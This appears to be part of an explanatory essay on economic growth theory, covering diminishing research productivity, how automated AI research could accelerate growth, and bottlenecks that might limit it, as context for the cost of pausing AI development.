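The economy could have a β of 3 even if ideas were no harder to find. Suppose each researcher always finds the same number of ideas, but each doubling of the total number of ideas raises TFP by only 26%. TFP is then proportional to the cube root of the number of ideas, and the β that economists would calculate from TFP is exactly 3. Steady growth would require just as much additional research as in Bloom and colleagues' account.

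In that case, the cost of a pause would also be the same, because it depends on how much growth additional research produces, whatever the reason. Fort and colleagues' results affect the calculation only if something people can change, such as market structure or regulation, has weakened the link between research and growth.

### Weak competition and slow adoption

Tadepalli thinks the most likely cause is a decline in allocative efficiency, which is how well markets shift business towards the most productive firms. If two firms have the same number of workers, and one produces 100 units per worker and the other 60, the average is 80 units per worker. If the more productive firm grows to employ three-quarters of the workers, the average rises to 90 without anyone inventing anything. If competition stops working and that firm cannot expand, the economy loses this source of growth.

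Tadepalli cites a 2017 study in which the economist Ryan Decker and colleagues found that the average US firm's productivity kept growing as fast as before, while less productive firms gained market share. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates compared several possible causes of the decline in business dynamism, which includes fewer new firms and more concentrated markets. According to their model, almost all of the decline happened because lagging firms now catch up with industry leaders more slowly.

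Tadepalli also points to share prices. In an April 2025 version of their paper, Fort and colleagues found that the stock-market value of the average patent had fallen, even though breakthroughs per dollar had risen. Tadepalli concludes that markets now reward good technology less. But investors would also value patents less if the inventions themselves had become less useful, so share prices alone are not enough to establish that conclusion.

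The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies this argument to AI. Goldschlag, one of the economists behind the patent study, works at this research organisation. The essay starts from Amodei's prediction that AI will soon amount to "a country of geniuses". It argues that millions of artificial geniuses may not produce a boom if a shortage of good research isn't what has slowed growth.

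The Economic Innovation Group suggests two causes besides the slow diffusion of ideas. Slower labour force growth has reduced the number of new companies, and large firms may use political connections to protect themselves. However, Goldschlag and another economist found that federal regulation alone cannot explain the decline in business dynamism.

These accounts do not fully agree. Tadepalli describes inefficient leading firms that keep their position while better firms fail to expand, whereas the Economic Innovation Group describes leading firms that are becoming more productive while other firms fall further behind. Breaking up leading firms might help in the first case, but in the second it could hurt the most productive companies.

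Market problems also cannot explain most of Bloom and colleagues' result. The decline in dynamism that these economists describe dates mainly from about 1980, but research productivity has been falling since the 1930s. Even if poor competition accounted for the whole fall in growth since then, research effort rose 23-fold, so research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold. Slow adoption does not explain why chip companies needed so many more researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors, since the transistor counts come from chips they built.

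Market problems could matter more for the period since 1977, during which research spending only tripled. How much they would reduce the benefit of AI researchers depends on how they slow growth. Suppose ideas would raise output by 2% a year, but bad regulation subtracts half a percentage point regardless of how many ideas there are. Growth is 1.5%, and doubling the contribution of ideas would add two points. Suppose instead that a quarter of the value of every idea is lost because other firms fail to adopt it. Growth is again 1.5%, but doubling the contribution of ideas would add only 1.5 points.

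The Economic Innovation Group's conclusion is therefore strongest if ideas spread less than they used to. Fort and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the fall in growth that patents do not explain, but did not measure it. They found that a firm's own patents are still associated with its growth, which suggests that a firm using AI to invent would benefit.

If adoption is the main constraint on growth, a pause does less harm for another reason. During the pause, existing AI models could still help lagging firms learn what the best firms already know. The economy would mainly lose inventions that it would have been slow to adopt anyway.

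Reforms that strengthen competition or help firms adopt new technology could also make up for some of the growth lost to a pause, which weakens the fear that growth will fade without better AI. But governments can adopt these reforms with or without a pause, and an economy that spreads ideas well would gain more from AI inventions. Successful reform would therefore make a pause easier to bear, but would also increase the growth lost to the pause.

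### Less able researchers

Another explanation for falling research productivity is that research expanded by drawing in less able people, as Ekerdt and Wu argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024). The number of US researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, the average ability of researchers must have fallen.

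Nobody can observe research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. They found that researchers who entered or left the profession between 2013 and 2015 earned about 6% less than other researchers. This suggests that people who only slightly prefer research to other careers are less able than the average researcher. The gap between high- and low-paid researchers has also widened since 1960, as one would expect if the profession now includes a broader range of ability.

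Ekerdt and Wu estimate from these patterns that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The main cause is the expansion of college education. But the share of graduates who go into research has declined, which by itself would have made researchers slightly more able. In a supplement to a later version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. They also report that the aptitude-test scores of scientists and engineers were lower and more spread out in a younger generation than in an older one, while those of other workers did not change in this way.

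Bloom and colleagues tried to correct for differences in talent by dividing research spending by wages, but Ekerdt and Wu show why this may not work. Suppose a lab employs ten equally able researchers at $100,000 each, for a total of $1 million. It then hires ten more who are half as able and earn half as much. Spending rises to $1.5 million, which matches the 50% increase in total ability. But the average wage falls to $75,000, and dividing $1.5 million by $75,000 gives 20 researchers, the same as a simple headcount. The correction works only if the wage used does not fall with average ability.

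A halving of average researcher ability explains only part of the decline in research productivity. Six times as many researchers with half the average ability amount to a threefold increase in research effort, and growth did not rise threefold. Ekerdt and Wu therefore conclude that "not only ideas are getting harder to find; researchers are too".

The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate depends mostly on widening pay gaps, which can have other causes. For example, top researchers may earn more because their employers' markets have grown. Ekerdt and Wu checked some other explanations and found that pay gaps widened just as much among researchers under 35, so an ageing workforce does not explain the widening. Allowing immigrants and US-born researchers to differ in ability reduces the estimated fall since 1970 from 38% to 32%.

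Ekerdt and Wu's supplement also reports that inventors who received their first patent in the 2000s or 2010s produced fewer citations and breakthroughs each than those who started in the 1980s. This seems to contradict Fort and colleagues, but the calculation compares inventors whose patents date from the same year, which removes any trend that all inventors share. Newer inventors can do worse than established contemporaries even while patents per research dollar rise. Ekerdt and Wu add that the newcomers may lack experience rather than ability.

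Falling ability among researchers, unlike the growing difficulty of problems, slows growth only until the share of people in research stops rising. Removing its effect from the data raises the models' predicted long-run growth rate by a factor of 1.85. That growth rate is inversely proportional to β, so β must be lower by the same factor. If that factor applied to the economy-wide β of 3, the corrected value would be about 1.6.

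A lower β would make a very long pause less harmful, because growth without better AI would fade less. In the Empty Planet example, technology would level off at about 1.8 times its present level instead of 1.6 times.

But AI researchers would also advance technology further. A one-off tenfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology about four times as advanced, compared with 2.15 times at a β of 3. Expanding an AI workforce also need not lower its average ability, since every copy of a model is as capable as the original. If selection explains much of the past decline and AI systems are able researchers, a pause would prevent considerably more growth than Bloom and colleagues' figures imply.

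### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

The economist Thomas Philippon argued in a 2022 paper, *Additive Growth*, that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Its growth rate would then fall over time, because the same annual gain is a smaller fraction of a higher level. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 1.5 points a year, for example, its growth rate falls from 1.5% to about 1.15% after 20 years and 0.86% after 50.

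In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), Guzey, Rischel and colleagues plotted the TFP data that Bloom and colleagues had used and found that it has followed a straight line since 1950. Crop yields have also risen by roughly constant amounts.

Linear and constant-percentage growth are hard to tell apart when growth is slow. By one measure that Guzey and colleagues cite, US TFP rose by a third between 1970 and 2019. A straight line and a constant-percentage curve between those two points differ by only about 1% at the midpoint, which is small compared with the swings caused by recessions. Fort and colleagues suggest that the rising elasticity of patents to research is indirect evidence against Philippon's view, though they do not develop the argument.

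Even if productivity grows by constant amounts, this explains only a small part of the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues found a 41-fold decline over a period in which technology roughly tripled, so measuring progress in amounts instead of percentages reduces the decline to about 14-fold. The rest comes from the large increase in research effort, which does not depend on how progress is measured.

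Bloom and colleagues made a similar point in their reply to Guzey and colleagues, arguing that if maintaining even linear progress takes exponentially more research, exponential progress must be harder still.

Additive growth makes stagnation less of a concern. If TFP keeps rising by the same amount each year, it will reach 2.5 times its present level in a century, so living standards would keep rising during a long pause. But Philippon's pattern describes how productivity has grown, not how it would respond to more research. If the annual gain barely responds to research effort, as the past century seems to suggest, AI researchers would add little to growth, and a pause would sacrifice little. If AI could multiply the annual gain, a pause would delay that increase, just as it would in the other models.

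### Problems with the case studies and with TFP

Guzey and colleagues argue more broadly that the results depend on how one defines an idea. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold fall in research productivity by defining an idea as something that raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

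Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of choosing definitions inconsistently. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured the years added to life expectancy, because life expectancy rises by constant amounts. In agriculture, they measured percentage growth in yields, although yields also rise by constant amounts. Guzey and colleagues argue that fitting the definition to the historical pace of progress guarantees that the measured flow of ideas will look constant, so any increase in the number of researchers appears as a fall in research productivity.

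This criticism damages the claim that ideas in the ordinary sense are getting harder to find, but it matters much less for forecasting growth. Living standards have grown exponentially, and the amount of research needed to sustain that growth does not depend on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues replied that they focus on exponential growth because ideas have no natural unit.

Guzey and colleagues also tried to show that even the result for chips is fragile. They started from Bloom and colleagues' lower estimate, an 8-fold rise in effort, and assumed that half of this research served other uses of semiconductors, which leaves a 4-fold rise. If the average researcher also became a quarter as productive because the best engineers moved into software, the rise disappears.

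They present this as hypothetical and think it extremely unlikely that the required research effort stayed constant. Their argument shows that the 18-fold figure is uncertain, but the decline disappears only if several favourable assumptions hold at once.

Their criticism of TFP is more serious, because the economy-wide estimates of β depend on that measure. TFP has fallen in countries that cannot have lost technology over the same period. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields increased by 16%, and life expectancy grew by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled.

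Total factor productivity (TFP) falls in recessions and when businesses are badly organised, so it is a poor guide to invention over a decade or in a single country. These effects matter much less over the period since the 1930s, because they are small compared with the rise in research effort.

TFP also misses much of the value of free products. Wikipedia helped put the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* out of business, which reduced measured output because people had paid for the encyclopaedia but pay nothing for Wikipedia. Guzey and colleagues therefore think official statistics greatly understate innovation.

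The same would apply to AI. If better models provided free tutoring or medical advice, much of the benefit would not appear in GDP, and people would lose more from a pause than official growth figures showed. A TFP-based estimate of the growth lost to a pause would have to add these benefits separately.

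## The case that automated research would speed growth sharply

Jones's forecasts of fading growth assume that technology does not affect the supply of researchers, but for most of history it did. Better farming fed more people, and more people came up with more improvements. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, according to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. This feedback loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children.

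AI could restore the feedback loop between economic growth and the number of researchers. If AI systems can do research, a richer economy can buy more chips to run them on, better chips can run more copies, and better software can get more work out of each chip. The supply of researchers would then grow with technology and no longer depend on births.

### When growth accelerates

Suppose research effort S is proportional to A^k, where k measures how strongly better technology increases research effort. Substituting this into the idea production function, g = α · A^(−β) · S, makes the growth rate proportional to

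A^(k−β)

If k is smaller than β, growth slows as technology advances. If the two are equal, growth is steady even with a constant population. If k is larger, growth accelerates.

For example, if k is 1, each doubling of technology doubles research effort. With β = 3, the same doubling cuts research productivity to an eighth, and growth falls to a quarter of its former rate. With β = 0.5, it cuts research productivity by only 29%, and growth rises by 41%.

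Acceleration can still be slow. If technology grows 1.5% a year today and k exceeds β by 0.5, technology doubles in 39 years, then in another 28, then in another 20. The doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only 133 years, after which the equation gives infinite technology. Economists call this point a singularity. The time until it arrives is

1 / ((k − β) × present growth rate)

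Real technology cannot become infinite. Research would reach physical limits first, β would rise above k, and growth would slow again. But in the formula, the starting speed matters as well as the condition for acceleration. A field that already improves by 15% a year would reach the same point in 13 years.

The mathematician Irving J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1966. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) turned the prediction into a single equation, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In that equation, how fast a machine improves depends on its capability, and one parameter determines whether improvement fades out or ends in a singularity.

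### Automating research and automating production

For the economy as a whole, k is probably too small if AI takes over only research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the main models, considered an economy in which machines do all the research while production still needs people. Output rises in proportion to technology and the stock of machines rises in proportion to output, so k is about 1, far below the economy's β of about 3.

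Automated research would still raise long-run growth if population kept growing. Let research effort grow with both technology and a population that grows at the rate n. Steady growth then requires β · g = k · g + n, which gives

g = n / (β − k)

With population growth of 1% a year and β = 3, automation would raise long-run growth from 0.3% to 0.5%. Trammell and Korinek also use Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of β, which corrects for the falling ability of human researchers. On that estimate, growth would rise from 0.6% to 1.5%, roughly the rate at which technology has grown in recent decades.

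Growth could be much faster for a while, because the world can build chips far more quickly than it can raise and educate scientists. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, as many as there are human ones. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, a continuous growth rate of 83% a year. If total research effort grew that fast, technology would grow about 28% a year under the steady-growth formula, even with β = 3.

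Higher spending alone could not sustain such a boom. Information-processing equipment accounts for just under 2% of US GDP, so spending on it could rise only about 50-fold before it absorbed the whole economy. If spending doubled every ten months, it would reach that limit in less than five years. After that, computing power could grow only as fast as the economy grew or chips improved. But Trammell and Korinek point out that even a temporary boom in research could hasten the invention of machines that do all other work too.

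Those machines would raise k. In Solow's equation, Y = A · K^c · L^(1−c), better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more machines, which raise output further. Capital ends up proportional to A^(1/(1−c)), so if machines do all the research, k is 1/(1−c). At roughly today's value of c, one-third, k is 1.5. If machines took over enough production to raise c to 0.8, k would be 5. With β = 3, growth accelerates once c passes two-thirds, which is where k passes 3.

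Fully automating production would speed growth even if AI didn't affect research. Labour is the main input that investors cannot simply buy more of. If robots could replace workers, doubling the number of robots and other machines could double output, including the output of new robots. If technology also improved, output would more than double. Forethought cites Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) for this argument.

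Trammell and Korinek calculate that if land and other natural resources, which remain scarce, earned 5% of income, long-run growth would be 20 times TFP growth, compared with 1.5 times today. TFP growth of 1% a year would then give economic growth of 20% a year. This route to rapid growth depends on robots being able to do physical work at a low enough cost, and hardly at all on whether ideas are getting harder to find.

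Some growth theories imply that automated research would not accelerate growth at all. Experiments may have to be done one after another, in which case adding researchers would only bring the growth rate closer to a fixed maximum. Faster research could also reduce the incentive to invest in it, because a company earns extra profits from a discovery only until a rival improves on it, which would happen sooner. Aghion, Jones and Jones built a model in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason.

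Trammell and Korinek also give reasons why estimates based on human researchers could be too pessimistic about AI. People added to a project are separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas developers can build a single larger AI system. A larger system might also combine more existing ideas at once than a human can hold in mind. Research productivity also falls much more slowly in some fields than the economy-wide β implies, and the fields that improve AI itself appear to be among them.

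### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, each with its own β. The supply of AI workers depends on the number and quality of chips and the efficiency of the software. Progress in chips or software therefore increases the workforce in every sector where AI can do some of the tasks.

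Automated research creates a technological loop. Better software gives chip designers more AI assistants, and the chips they design give software researchers more assistants too. AI also creates an economic loop, in which it raises output and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In money terms, a dollar spent on running AI must eventually bring in more than a dollar of output.

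A simplified example with two fields shows why the links between them matter. Suppose software and chip research both have a β of 1, so each doubling of a technology halves research productivity in its own field. Doubling either technology multiplies research effort by 2^0.6 in its own field and by 2^0.5 in the other. Neither field can accelerate alone, because 2^0.6 is less than the doubling of effort needed to offset the halved productivity. But if both technologies double, research effort in each field rises by a factor of 2^1.1, which is slightly more than a doubling, so growth accelerates.

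In this model, whether growth becomes explosive depends only on labour's share of income, the β of each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. Davidson and colleagues use Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β, which are about 3 for the whole economy and 0.2 for chips. For AI software, they use a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality had fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012.

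Under these estimates, growth would become explosive once AI automated just 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to this as automating a task in the production of final goods.

The effect of automation on growth is small at first and rises steeply near the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth, while automating 13% would make it explosive. The formula g = n/(β − k) shows the same pattern. With β = 3, raising k from 0 to 1.5 doubles growth, and a further increase of half that size, to 2.25, doubles it again. A government that watched only the growth rate would therefore get little warning before growth became explosive.

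Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. This happens even though 5% is well below the 13% threshold, because software research is fully automated.

The result depends on the assumption that doing more of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. Under that assumption, if AI does 13% of the tasks in a sector and the supply of AI workers grows a thousandfold, output rises about 2.5-fold. A millionfold increase raises output sixfold, and there is no upper limit. If the tasks left to humans instead limit total output, additional AI workers become less and less useful. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and find that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks fast enough.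 However, the six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out.

The timing is also sensitive to small errors in β. Halving the gap between k and β doubles the time to a singularity under the formula, and Davidson and colleagues say that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach one. Much also depends on the low β for chips. Trammell and Korinek point out that it assumes the chip industry gained nothing from progress in other industries. If discoveries in optics or materials contributed to chip progress, the β for chip research alone would be higher. The 13% figure is therefore more useful as evidence that modest automation could matter a great deal than as a forecast of when growth will take off.

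### Returns to research inside AI

Forethought measures returns by r, the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research on it doubles. In the idea production function, A^β is proportional to cumulative research, so r equals 1/β. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the technology, k is 1 and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

| Field | r | β |
|---|---|---|
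| US economy | 0.3 | 3 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Chip technology | 5 | 0.2 |

The software estimates come from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and measure how much less computing a program needs to do the same job. Research also raises r by making AI capable of new tasks, while limited computing power for experiments lowers it. Davidson and Houlden adjusted for both in a study that Forethought cites, and estimated r for AI software at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought therefore puts the chance that software research alone would sustain acceleration at only about 50%.

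For chip technology, Forethought starts with an r of 5 and cuts it to 3, because human thought accounts for only about 60% of the inputs to chip research. It then doubles r to 6, since better chips allow smarter AI as well as more of it, and lowers it to about 4 because discoveries will get harder. Experts think current chip designs are approaching physical limits, so Forethought puts the chance that chip research alone would sustain acceleration at about 65%. If robots could also build the chip factories, the chance for all three loops combined would be about 90%.

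These odds are subjective, and Forethought describes the note as rough. They leave out regulation and other human causes of delay. They are also about AI progress, which could speed up while most of the economy changed slowly.

Even a software explosion might be short. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the current pace, into one year. Its size depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, on r, and on how far software is from the limits of efficiency.

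The past record may overstate r because researchers have had ever more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new algorithms help far more in large training runs than in small ones. Some of what looks like better software therefore comes from bigger computers, which a software loop alone would not provide. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. This is a guess without data from the companies.

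Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Automated researchers can filter data and write new examples. But if a large part of the gain came from collecting more of the internet, they cannot repeat it by thinking harder. The experiment used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations per model, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model requires, so the proportions could differ for frontier models.

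### The pace of AI research in 2025 and 2026

AI software has improved quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, compared with about threefold in the 2024 study. The studies used different methods, so the higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that progress has sped up.

Research inputs have also grown fast, so fast progress alone does not imply a low β. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort grew at that rate, sixfold annual progress would imply a β of about 0.7, and threefold annual progress would imply a β of about 1.1. With k = 1, progress would accelerate in the first case and slow in the second.

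The most striking sign of acceleration is in OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the record, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

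If AI researchers caused this, it would be strong evidence that automation can more than offset diminishing returns. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and use computing power that was already available. Loss would then drop steeply before progress returned to a slower pace.

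Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn from trial and error, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which OpenAI's loss fell but two capability indices showed no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

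In another investigation, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

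Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed when AI doubles the pace of progress, compared with the best sustained pace before AI helped much. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed it.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that now includes a comment on METR's findings, suspects that Anthropic's speedup had another cause. OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's later doubling may be the same improvement a year late, in which case each lab sped up once and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice.

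Even if AI did double the pace of research at Anthropic, that alone would not show whether k exceeds β, because a one-off increase in research effort would also speed up progress at first. Several further speedups while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed constant would be better evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

Mathematics offers an example outside AI development. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so a large enough increase in research effort can overcome the growing difficulty of a field, at least for a time.

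The count gives little information about β, because it covers a single burst of results and nobody has measured the AI effort behind them. Mathematics is also unusually easy to automate, because it needs no laboratory or clinical trial and a computer can check a proof, whereas a new drug or battery has to work in the physical world.

### Pausing electricity in 1880

In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, Matthew Barnett argues that pausing AI would stop most other progress as well, because AI able to replace human labour would raise growth by a factor of ten or more and eventually drive most innovation. He writes that a pause today is "like proposing to pause electricity in 1880". He is responding to people who want a pause and often say that they favour economic growth but are making an exception for a single dangerous technology.

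The comparison fits a long pause better than a short one. Halting work on electricity in 1880 would have done little harm that year, but a halt lasting decades would have deprived people of the motors, appliances and radios that engineers went on to build.

Barnett's argument also assumes that existing AI is about as primitive as the electrical equipment of 1880. One reader of his essay predicted that growth would exceed 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at its 2027 level, because companies would keep adapting it to robots and other uses. On that view, a pause that leaves existing models in use would forgo much less growth than Barnett fears. Another commenter objected that most proposals for a pause would restrict the supply of chips, which developers need to train robots, partly to generate training data in simulations.

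Barnett's tenfold increase in growth also requires AI to replace workers throughout the economy. If AI automated research but not production, Trammell and Korinek's formula would give a much smaller long-run increase. The electricity comparison therefore depends as much on progress in robotics as on automated research.

Jones replies to this kind of argument that existential risk is also highest in the worlds where AI raises growth the most. Electricity posed no comparable danger in 1880. Barnett answers that new technologies have always destroyed what people considered their world, as farming destroyed many hunter-gatherer cultures, and he considers such losses acceptable for the sake of progress.

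Rapid progress would also leave less time to make AI safe. If a software explosion compressed three years of AI progress into one, safety researchers would have a third as long to study each new generation of models before the next one replaced it.

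## The case that bottlenecks would keep AI's effect on growth modest

Suppose a research project takes two months, one to write software and one to run a laboratory experiment. If AI writes the software instantly, the project still takes a month. That is twice as fast, but further progress in AI coding can't shorten the project any more because the experiment is now the bottleneck.

Forecasts of explosive growth depend heavily on how common such bottlenecks are, and Davidson and colleagues left them out of their six-year simulation. If most tasks are more like the experiment, AI could become extremely good at the tasks it does and still add little to growth for decades.

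### The elasticity of substitution

Economists often describe bottlenecks with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. With M for the work that machines do, H for the work that people do, and w for the weight of the machines' tasks, it reads

output = [w · M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) · H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of machine work leads firms to use about 2% more of it relative to human work. If M keeps growing while H stays fixed, output can grow without limit when σ is 1 or more. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and output has a ceiling.

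The table shows how many times output rises if machines do half the tasks and the amount of human work stays the same.

| σ | Ten times the machine work | A thousand times | Unlimited machine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The two-month project corresponds to a σ of 0.5, because its total time is the sum of the times its two parts take. If the programmers could all help with the experiment and halve its duration, the maximum speedup would rise from twofold to fourfold. The effect of a bottleneck therefore also depends on what people do after AI takes over their old tasks.

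### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the whole US economy. They call essential tasks that are hard to speed up "weak links". They set σ at 0.3, the average that an analysis of many earlier studies found for substitution between capital and labour.

They also point to spending on computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computers got cheaper.

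With a σ this low, even unlimited amounts of some kinds of work add little. Software is about 2% of US GDP, and an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by about 1%. If AI did half of all the work people now do, covering every job that needs only a computer, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. At a σ of 0.75, GDP would more than triple. These calculations hold all other work fixed, so they leave out what displaced workers would go on to produce.

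Jones and Tonetti forecast growth by first measuring past automation. In their model, firms automate a task once machines become as cheap as people. The switch saves nothing at that moment because the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines keep improving while people's productivity at the task mostly stays the same.

Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool, OpenAI's Deep Research, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by a given year. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

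This result depends heavily on Deep Research's estimate of the pace of automation. If that estimate is twice the true pace, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, using a β of 3. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

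Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few per cent of tasks. If they can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, but if they can do everything, growth explodes. In the slow scenario, the two cases look almost the same for the next 75 years.

The slow scenario is also close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback from technology to research in a single number, and growth explodes if that number exceeds 1, just as it does when k exceeds β. In the slow scenario the number is 0.95. With population growing 1% a year, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though only after a very long time. The scenario is therefore evidence that acceleration could be slow, but only weak evidence that growth will stay modest forever.

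The main objection to these forecasts is that AI may take over tasks much sooner than past machines did. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 for this reason. It cites growth of 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, whereas their March 2026 draft gives just under 10%. They evidently revised the figure after that draft, in which they warned that the numbers might change.

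### Diminishing returns and human buyers

Full automation removes weak links, but diminishing returns to research might still prevent explosive growth. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, makes this argument in response to Erdil and Besiroglu, who had argued that AI able to replace workers could raise growth to 30% a year. It contends that Bloom and colleagues' findings seem to "severely undercut" such forecasts.

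Erdil and Besiroglu had already allowed for falling research productivity. Suppose AI replaces workers, so that investors can build more of nearly every input. Let a be the percentage by which output rises when these inputs grow by 1% and technology stays the same. More research inputs also improve technology, and Bloom and colleagues' results imply a gain of about 0.32% for each 1% increase. Growth accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1:

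a + 0.32 > 1

The threshold for a is therefore 0.68. This is nearly the same as Trammell and Korinek's threshold of two-thirds for c, because 1/β is 0.32 when β is about 3.

FAI replies that the figure of 0.32 will not stay constant and will probably fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. If it fell to 0.2, *a* would have to exceed 0.8. If it reached zero, only inputs with no diminishing returns could sustain even steady growth.

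FAI supports this prediction with an analogy rather than a measurement. It argues that guest workers in Qatar are treated poorly because the supply of migrants is almost unlimited, so each additional worker is worth little to employers. But in that case labour becomes plentiful while other inputs do not, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu assume that factories and machines multiply along with AI workers. The analogy would apply if land, energy or another essential input stayed scarce.

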